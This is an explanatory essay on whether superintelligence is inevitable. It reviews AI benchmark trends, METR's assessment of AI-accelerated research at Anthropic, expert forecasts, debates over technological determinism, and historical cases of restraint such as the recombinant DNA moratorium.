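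Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The first reasoning models scored about 137, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found that the rate of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024. Since September 2024, the best public models have improved at a roughly steady rate, without clearly speeding up again.

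ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a player can learn on the spot. The player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model had "saturated" the test with a score of 99.9%.

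The foundation's own figure for Astra was 62.7%, using the same standard harness it uses for every developer's model. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers between moves. The 99.9% is also genuine, but it came from a second harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The higher score is the better guide to what OpenAI's whole product can do, while the lower one is more useful for comparing models. The progress in six months is enormous on either score, but the 37-point gain from better memory management shows how much a test result can depend on the set-up.

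Doing a job is very different from playing a game. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, to a standard a client would accept. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed about 2.5% of the projects. A year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, while no other model in its comparison got above 21.3%. The 41.3% is Anthropic's own figure, and even at that rate most of the projects failed.

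### AI that works on AI

Until 2026, there was almost no direct evidence about whether AI could add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Developers are now publishing figures on how much AI helps them build the next model.

The most striking figures, which come from Anthropic, are the least informative. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In September it said that, by its own models' ratings, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

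It matters more whether the models themselves are improving faster. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

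METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the measurement behind this conclusion. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

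METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which brings its result close to Anthropic's. An increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so on these figures AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above two. Even so, Anthropic can be progressing twice as fast without AI alone having doubled its pace.

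The result is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to employees' estimates that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

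Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In remarks reported by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

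People who have read the same evidence disagree about what it shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called that decision impossible to reconcile with METR's estimate.

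OpenAI's figures are more uneven. In its autumn update to *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) succeed at real research work inside the company.

| Research work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers value the help. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

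### Faster is different from self-sustaining

Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster. The faster research produces better AI, which adds a further speed-up, and so on. As with machines that design their successors, gains that halve each round soon level off. If each round adds 90% as much as the last, the total speed-up approaches 100%, so research ends up twice as fast and stays there. Only if each round adds at least as much as the last does the process run away. In general, when each round adds a fraction g of the previous round's gain, the total is

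first gain / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1.

A company whose pace has doubled could therefore be in either situation. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, which in this simple model means that g was still below 1. METR's finding two months later doesn't refute this, because g can't be inferred from a measured speed-up. But g could still rise. METR was told that most of the gain at Anthropic still came from AI assisting people, and saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

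In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz interprets the progress so far as alarming. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, possibly less than a year away. But he also writes that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, and that the developers could stop or others could stop them.

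### Power, memory and method

Training larger models takes more electricity and chips. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch estimated that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits.

The compute used for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that can't continue for another decade. Ten years of such growth would multiply compute by a million. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient every year, after ten years they would use about 1/29 as much energy for the same work. If a training run draws 100 megawatts today, one a million times larger would then draw about 3.6 million megawatts, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations. Developers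 will have to slow the growth of compute long before then, or find much more efficient methods.

Memory is a more immediate constraint. AI chips need very fast memory beside the processor, or they sit idle waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. Demand from AI data centres helped push memory prices up sharply from late 2025.

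These limits may delay superintelligence without preventing it. The acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in compute, so better methods can make up for some scarcity. METR found no evidence that compute, data or a shortage of ideas would block further progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times as it learned more. A year is also a short period for judging whether superintelligence will ever exist.

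Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, said in September 2026 that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs an internal model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He doubts that a system can get such a model mainly from text. LeCun has since started a company to build machines that have one. If he is right, the current trend may stall, but he does not predict that machines will never reach human-level intelligence.

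The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a related objection, that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data and that AI will need to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus is right that high scores can hide strange failures. However, ARC-AGI-3 tried to test the weakness he describes, and models' scores on its standard harness rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* also came out just before some of the fastest progress in the field's history, so his objection is now a better reason to doubt AI's reliability than to expect progress to stop.

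### What a rising score leaves out

METR's method could not detect superintelligence even if its measurements were perfect. It measures each task by how long a person takes, so it can use only tasks that people can finish. It could not include a proof that no expert has ever found, for example, because nobody knows how long an expert would need. An infinite time horizon would show that a model could do whatever skilled people can do in the fields tested, but superintelligence would have to go far beyond that in virtually all domains.

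The trend could still show that human-level machines are close, but only if success on tests carries over to ordinary work. If the horizon is 16 hours now and doubles every four months, it would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, after seven doublings, or 28 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about four years.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such extrapolations already fail. He points to OpenAI's internal data, where agents in October completed just under half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. By contrast, a model from the spring had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tests. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, which are easy to include in a test, whereas most real work is messier.

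The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. METR's human testers usually start a task without knowing the code and may need far longer than an employee who knows it, which makes METR's horizons look longer. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor of eight, that is three doublings, or one year at the recent pace, which would matter little to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Naam claims that the gap is growing, which would be a stronger objection. He finds that between June and October the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the trend predicts. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, but if the pattern continues, the test scores will become a steadily worse guide to real work.

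Another problem with extrapolation is that several curves can fit the same history. Epoch AI has compared shapes from a straight line to an exponential. One forecast might gain 14 index points every year, while another starts at the same pace but doubles its speed every three years. After one year, they would differ by less than 2 points. The confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is about 7 points wide, so nobody could tell the two apart. After ten years, the first would have gained 140 points and the second about 550. The index also has no score that marks human level or superintelligence, so we wouldn't know what a gain of 550 points meant.

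### What forecasters expect

Forecasters try to weigh all this evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario rather than a survey.

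| Source | The event | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | This happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
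| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence exists | Developers keep racing | End of 2027 |

The dates in the first four rows are medians, and the Metaculus ones are as of July 2026. Much of the spread between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. For example, a system could pass every exam on the easier Metaculus list and still do a lawyer's job badly.

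The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the definitions are close. AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than for every *task*, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The exact year in either forecast therefore deserves little weight.

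Only the AI Futures Project puts a date on superintelligence itself. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of reaching the human level, and a 10% chance that it would take only two years. *AI 2027* assumes that this step will be much faster. The scenario's dates also rely on METR's time-horizon trend, so if Naam is right about the trend, the scenario loses support too. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a stronger warning after METR's report on Anthropic. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes him as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

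The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the easiest figure to misread. It is a conditional forecast, the panel's answer to "if AGI arrives before 2100, when?" The panel gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all. By definition, half of that probability falls before the conditional median, so

P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel's numbers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a further 40% chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If the second 40% were spread evenly over the half-century, AGI would become more likely than not by about 2062.

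The calculation is only approximate, because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 70%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two figures gives 28.5%, 40% and 35%, with a median of 35%.

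The panel may also be too cautious, since the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Raising the 80% to 95% would bring the chance by 2050 to about 48% if the conditional date stayed the same, and an earlier date would raise that chance further. All these figures are for AGI, so the chance of superintelligence by 2050 can be no higher and is probably lower.

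The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20%. Two panels could both give 2050 as their conditional date even if one thought AGI almost certain this century and the other gave it a one in ten chance. The 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never, without separating the possible reasons. Some panellists may doubt that the technology will work, while others may expect a catastrophe or a deliberate halt.

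## Does every possible technology eventually get made?

Most important technologies probably get made if people keep doing research for long enough. But research could end first, and people could leave one technology alone while they develop others. The history of invention is also a better guide to what people can make than to when they will make it or how they will use it.

### Bostrom's conjecture

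In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is similar to Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible, but more careful. According to the conjecture, if scientific research and technological development don't effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

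Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. His conjecture is about basic capabilities, which are roughly things people can do, such as fly or talk across an ocean, so it doesn't predict any particular device. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but if they never stop, the sand fills the whole box. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, if nobody worked on superintelligence for 200 years but chips and neuroscience kept improving, a small group might be able to build it cheaply.

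The conjecture is about what happens if research doesn't effectively cease. Bostrom points out that someone could accept it and still think research will stop before it has produced everything possible.

He also gives two ways the conjecture itself could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues.

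The second possibility matters most for human choice. If a treaty permanently stopped everyone from building superintelligence while medicine, physics and ordinary software carried on, research wouldn't have ceased. The conjecture's condition would be met, but the conjecture would be false. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a treaty must fail, because accepting the conjecture already means assuming that the treaty will fail.

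Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, for example. Superintelligence may be harder than most technologies to build without using, because developers have to run a system to train and test it, and a superintelligent system might be dangerous during the tests.

### The Mechanize essay

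Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, "to a first approximation". In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain, because barriers can delay the water but it still reaches the valley floor.

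Bostrom's conjecture doesn't require technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path that people's choices barely alter. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or inventions might arrive gradually instead.

Barnett and colleagues apply their view to the automation of work. A vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner, but someone still has to be in the room. An autonomous robot removes that limit, since a factory could make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues expect the same advantage in nearly every job, so they think machines that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them. Machines that could do every job would meet most definitions of AGI, but even if the essay is right, superintelligence still requires a further step.

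The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so its authors have an interest in persuading engineers that the work will happen anyway. Their historical evidence still deserves an answer.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

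Barnett and colleagues take such cases as evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They think the same happened with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train it became available only around 2020.

Sociologists have made this argument for over a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. In one example, which Kelly (2010) quotes, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. They concluded that no invention depends on a single inventor and that an invention becomes inevitable when its preconditions are in place. However,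 they also thought that nobody could identify an inevitable invention in advance, which makes it hard to use their list to predict superintelligence.

Robert K. Merton, who did the most to develop the idea, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. People have some control over what investigators concentrate on, because they decide what to fund and forbid.

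Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individuals are replaceable. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly observes that if Charles Darwin had died on his voyage, we would now celebrate Alfred Wallace as the discoverer of natural selection. Similarly, if ten AI companies each have an independent 30% chance of building something, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one company drops out, the chance falls only to 96%. But this assumes that whatever stops one company doesn't stop the others. A law or a chip shortage that stopped all ten would reduce the chance to zero, and we can't estimate how likely that is from a list of simultaneous inventions.

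The list also omits every invention that nobody made. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a model to show how inventors could duplicate each other's work by chance. Suppose 1,000 inventions are within reach, and 1,000 inventors each pick one at random. On average, about 368 inventions will have one inventor, 264 will have two or more, and 368 will have none. Historians of this imaginary world could compile a longer list of duplicated inventions than Ogburn and Thomas did, even though its inventors had missed more than a third of what they could have made.

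A determinist can reply that new inventors keep arriving. If another 1,000 try in each generation, only about seven of the inventions will still be unmade after five generations. So simultaneous invention fits Bostrom's conjecture quite well, but it is weak evidence that any particular invention will come soon. Real inventors also don't choose at random. Generation after generation, they may avoid the same projects because they are illegal or unprofitable.

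### Isolated societies

Inventors who work at the same time often share a scientific culture, and Darwin and Wallace had read the same book by Thomas Malthus. Societies that have had no contact with each other are a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separate from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless both had irrigated farming, cities with street grids, currency, the concept of zero and tax collectors. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

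Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the Mechanize view in *Technocalvinism*, naming it after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before people were born who would be saved. He points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long without using wheeled vehicles on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals that could pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves.

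Some societies have lost technologies they had. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand years.

The history of the wheel supports both sides. Mesoamerican toymakers invented it independently of Europe and Asia, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, yet their societies didn't use it for transport, the purpose that seems obvious to us. The two sides disagree partly because societies can independently develop the same ability but differ in everything else about it, including how they use it.

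| Do societies converge on... | Example |
|---|---|
| the capability? | Several civilisations invented writing independently. |
| the date? | More than 1,400 years separate the Greek astronomical machine from the next devices of similar complexity. |
| the form? | People wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. |
| the use? | Eurasians put wheels on carts, and Mesoamericans put them on toys. |

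Even in a single modern country, a working device can arrive decades before people use it widely. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly remembers seeing a working picture phone at the 1964 New York World's Fair. People expected to have one soon, but 45 years passed before he wrote about using one with his family.

If societies converge only on broad capabilities, superintelligence might be very likely to arrive eventually without being 50-inevitable. With a 45-year delay, many people alive today would never see it. Its form and use could vary even more than its timing. One society might build a system that only answers questions, while another gave a similar system control of its army.

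Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. AI had similar help. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that relied on donors who didn't expect a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. We can't check that estimate, but the choices probably made some difference to the timing.

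Some determinists accept much of this. *Water Above the Ocean* claims the determinist label and agrees that technology strongly shapes society, but notes that plenty of water never reaches the valley floor. Some sits in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology despite strong incentives to adopt it. But they are a small community inside a society that does adopt it, so they show only that a group can opt out for a long time, which is much easier than stopping everyone else.

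### Which cases count?

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge apparent exceptions, including nuclear power and human cloning, so they make a narrower claim. They argue that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes or whose benefits come slowly, but can't forgo one that quickly gives its owners an overwhelming economic or military advantage. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has offered an explanation of why competition would keep people from forgoing such a technology.

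The narrower claim, that people eventually build any technology that gives a decisive advantage, is easier to defend, and superintelligence would probably give one. But Drago complains that the claim can't be refuted, because determinists conclude that any technology people adopt gave a decisive advantage and any they reject didn't. His complaint is fair if determinists judge the advantage afterwards, but they could avoid the problem by estimating a technology's value before finding out whether anyone built it.

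In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will" (quoted in Dave Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability*). Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being since. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that one generation is too short to judge. They may be right, but in 1998 the argument that someone else would do it anyway sounded just as convincing.

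Determinists could also argue that the Maya and the ancient Greeks don't tell us much about modern technology. Matthijs Maas, who writes about the history of technology and the future of AI, responds in *No True Scotland* by warning that the argument can become circular. If only societies with stone monuments, roads and armies count as civilisations, then every civilisation will have them. Cahokia, in North America, became a powerful hierarchical society without writing. Much of the evidence has also disappeared. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

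The best argument for discounting older societies is that industrial capitalism changed how technology develops. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought a capitalist economy acts as a "force field" that makes the path of technical change more predictable. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Candidates include cheap coal, a large population, the printing press and a culture of improvement. Until they agree, nobody can be sure which earlier technologies were dead ends.

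Maas is right that older cases belong in the evidence, and he accepts that recent ones usually tell us more. But Heilbroner's point still matters for AI, because an AI company can lose its customers within months to a better model, whereas a Maya trader who carried goods on foot didn't have to worry about foreign rivals with carts. Older societies show that people can leave a useful technology alone when little forces them to adopt it, but they are weaker evidence about an industry in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay ahead.

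### Rare events

Another objection to determinism is that a few decisions can change history. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. If either had decided differently, there might have been a nuclear war, and there might be no AI companies today.

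A determinist can answer that a war would only have postponed AI, because the survivors would have rebuilt their industries and eventually invented computers again. Printing spread even though its timing and effects varied between places. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it was less useful there than in Europe because Chinese has thousands of characters.

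Rare events are therefore good evidence that people can't predict the date or effects of an invention. But unless some of them could end development permanently, they don't count against the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

### Forecasts as readings of history

Much of the argument so far has been about how to interpret the past. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make the same point about the whole debate over whether AI will transform society. They argue that people disagree less about the machines than about how technology changes over time. They distinguish "strong transformationalists", who are certain of the transformation, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. They count Bostrom among the weak ones because he makes the outcome depend on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and he can't guarantee either.

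Fisher and Severini identify three questions that forecasters have to answer, at least implicitly:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it?
- Over how long a period can anyone make useful predictions about technology?
- Will innovation outpace the obstacles to it, keep up with them or fall behind?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that as each technology slows down, a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, his long-standing critic, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve for endless exponential growth. Both kinds of curve have produced poor forecasts. The historian Henry Adams wrote in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since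 reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini say that science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions. That is true, but evidence can still make some answers more likely. METR's measurements, for example, help show how fast AI is improving, even if they can't show how long the improvement will last. The completion conjecture is also a weaker claim than the one Fisher and Severini's transformationalists make, since slow progress would be enough if it never stopped. Growing obstacles would refute the conjecture only if no amount of further work could overcome them.

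Fisher and Severini's most important point is that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. If companies and governments think AGI is certain, each has a reason to get there first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is a serious problem for the comparison with a stream, because water runs downhill whatever anyone believes, while AGI depends on investors who would stop paying for it if they stopped believing in it.

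### Why unlimited time doesn't guarantee it

Superintelligence isn't certain, even in the long run, if development could permanently end before anyone builds it. This is a problem even for determinists who stop predicting a date but still insist that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone creates superintelligence and a 1% chance that development ends for good. Assume that the two can't happen in the same year. There is then a 97% chance that neither happens and the next year begins with the same odds. The chance of creation in the first year is 0.02, in the second 0.97 × 0.02, in the third 0.97² × 0.02, and so on. The eventual probability is the sum of them all:

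0.02 + (0.97 × 0.02) + (0.97² × 0.02) + ... = 0.02 / (1 − 0.97) = 2/3

After a century, there is about a 63% chance that superintelligence exists, about a 32% chance that development has ended without it, and a 5% chance that neither has happened. Given more time, one of the first two outcomes will happen in the remaining 5% of cases too, but the chance of superintelligence never rises above two thirds.

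In general, if the yearly chance of creation is c and the yearly chance of a permanent end is e, the probability that the technology is eventually created is c / (c + e). This depends only on the ratio of c to e, so if both chances were ten times smaller, either outcome would take longer but the probability would still be two thirds.

Even with unlimited time and nothing to end development, a technology might never be made. If the chance of making it were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the chance of it ever being made would be below 2%. Bostrom similarly argues that civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover will eventually break out of the cycle, but only if their chance of doing so doesn't shrink to zero too quickly.

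### What could end development for good?

Human extinction, perhaps through an engineered pandemic, would prevent superintelligence from ever being built. So would a collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild an advanced civilisation. A very stable political system could also prevent it, such as a world government with enough surveillance to enforce a permanent ban. Extinction caused by a superintelligence wouldn't count, because someone would have had to create the superintelligence first.

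A determinist has good reasons to think that 1% a year is too high. That rate implies a 63% chance that development would end within a century if nobody created superintelligence. Bostrom cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who put humanity's odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%, and the philosopher John Leslie, who gave a 30% chance of extinction within five centuries. Spread evenly over those periods, the risks are at least 0.7% a year for Rees and about 0.07% a year for Leslie.

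| Yearly chance of creation | Yearly chance of a permanent end | Eventual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 0.7% (from Rees) | 74% |
| 2% | 0.07% (from Leslie) | 97% |
| 20% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 17% |

These figures are rough. Leslie relied partly on a controversial argument about our place in human history, and Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. General estimates of extinction risk may also include the danger from superintelligence itself, which should be excluded here. But they leave out a permanent ban, which would end development without killing anyone.

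Determinists can also argue that most disasters wouldn't be permanent. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from. If he is right, a nuclear war or an economic depression would usually delay superintelligence without ruling it out. The danger might also decline, for instance if people settled other planets. If the 1% risk halved every 20 years and the chance of creation stayed at 2%, the eventual probability would rise to about 83%.

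The strongest reply may be that 2% is too low for the yearly chance of creating superintelligence. If recent progress means that the chance is 20%, superintelligence has a 95% chance of arriving first, even with a 1% chance each year that something ends development. But a determinist who wants certainty has to show that nothing can end development before then, and these numbers still leave a 5% chance that something will.

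A permanent ban is the outcome whose probability is hardest to estimate. Bostrom writes that giving up technological development altogether would require enough people to want to stop, no country or underground group to continue, and the policy to last for tens of thousands of years. He adds that enforcing the policy, for example through mind control or total surveillance, might transform human life as much as the technology would have.

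A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict people much less than a broader ban, because they could keep developing other technologies. But progress in those technologies would gradually make superintelligence easier to build, so the ban would become harder to enforce and might well eventually fail.

Even a ban that eventually failed could lower the probability that superintelligence is ever built. Suppose a ban prevented it for exactly 50 years, while the yearly chance that development ends for some other reason stayed at 1%. Development would have about a 61% chance of still being possible afterwards. Multiplying that by the original 67% probability gives about 40%, although much of the reduction might come from disasters. With Leslie's much smaller risk, the same ban would lower the probability only from about 97% to 93%. In both cases, superintelligence would not have been 50-inevitable,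 because the ban prevented it for 50 years.

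## Have societies ever held back a valuable technology?

Societies have held back valuable technologies several times, in some cases for decades. Governments have abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, voters have closed working power stations, and nobody has verifiably cloned a human being. So people don't always build whatever is possible and useful. But in most of these cases people kept the underlying ability and gave up only some ways of using it, and the rewards were usually much smaller than what companies expect from superintelligence. These cases therefore don't make restraint likely for superintelligence.

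In The Guardian, Lovely argues that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". He cites limits on DNA research, human cloning, nuclear power and nuclear weapons, as well as several arms treaties. How well each case supports his argument depends on what people gave up, how badly they wanted it and who made them stop.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, joined the genes of a virus that might cause cancer to genes from a human gut bacterium. Other researchers soon learned to copy DNA from any organism and to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Berg feared that an experiment could start an epidemic. In a letter published in July 1974, he and other scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium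 on potentially dangerous technology* calls the letter a first in the history of science.

The commercial value of the work was still unclear, but scientists had a strong incentive to continue, because a laboratory that ignored the letter might have made famous discoveries first. Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist who wanted the research halted, suggested that the Nobel Committee announce that it would never give a prize in the field. Berg won a Nobel Prize for work in the field in 1980. No law backed the moratorium, which depended on a small community of scientists who cared what their colleagues and funders thought of them.

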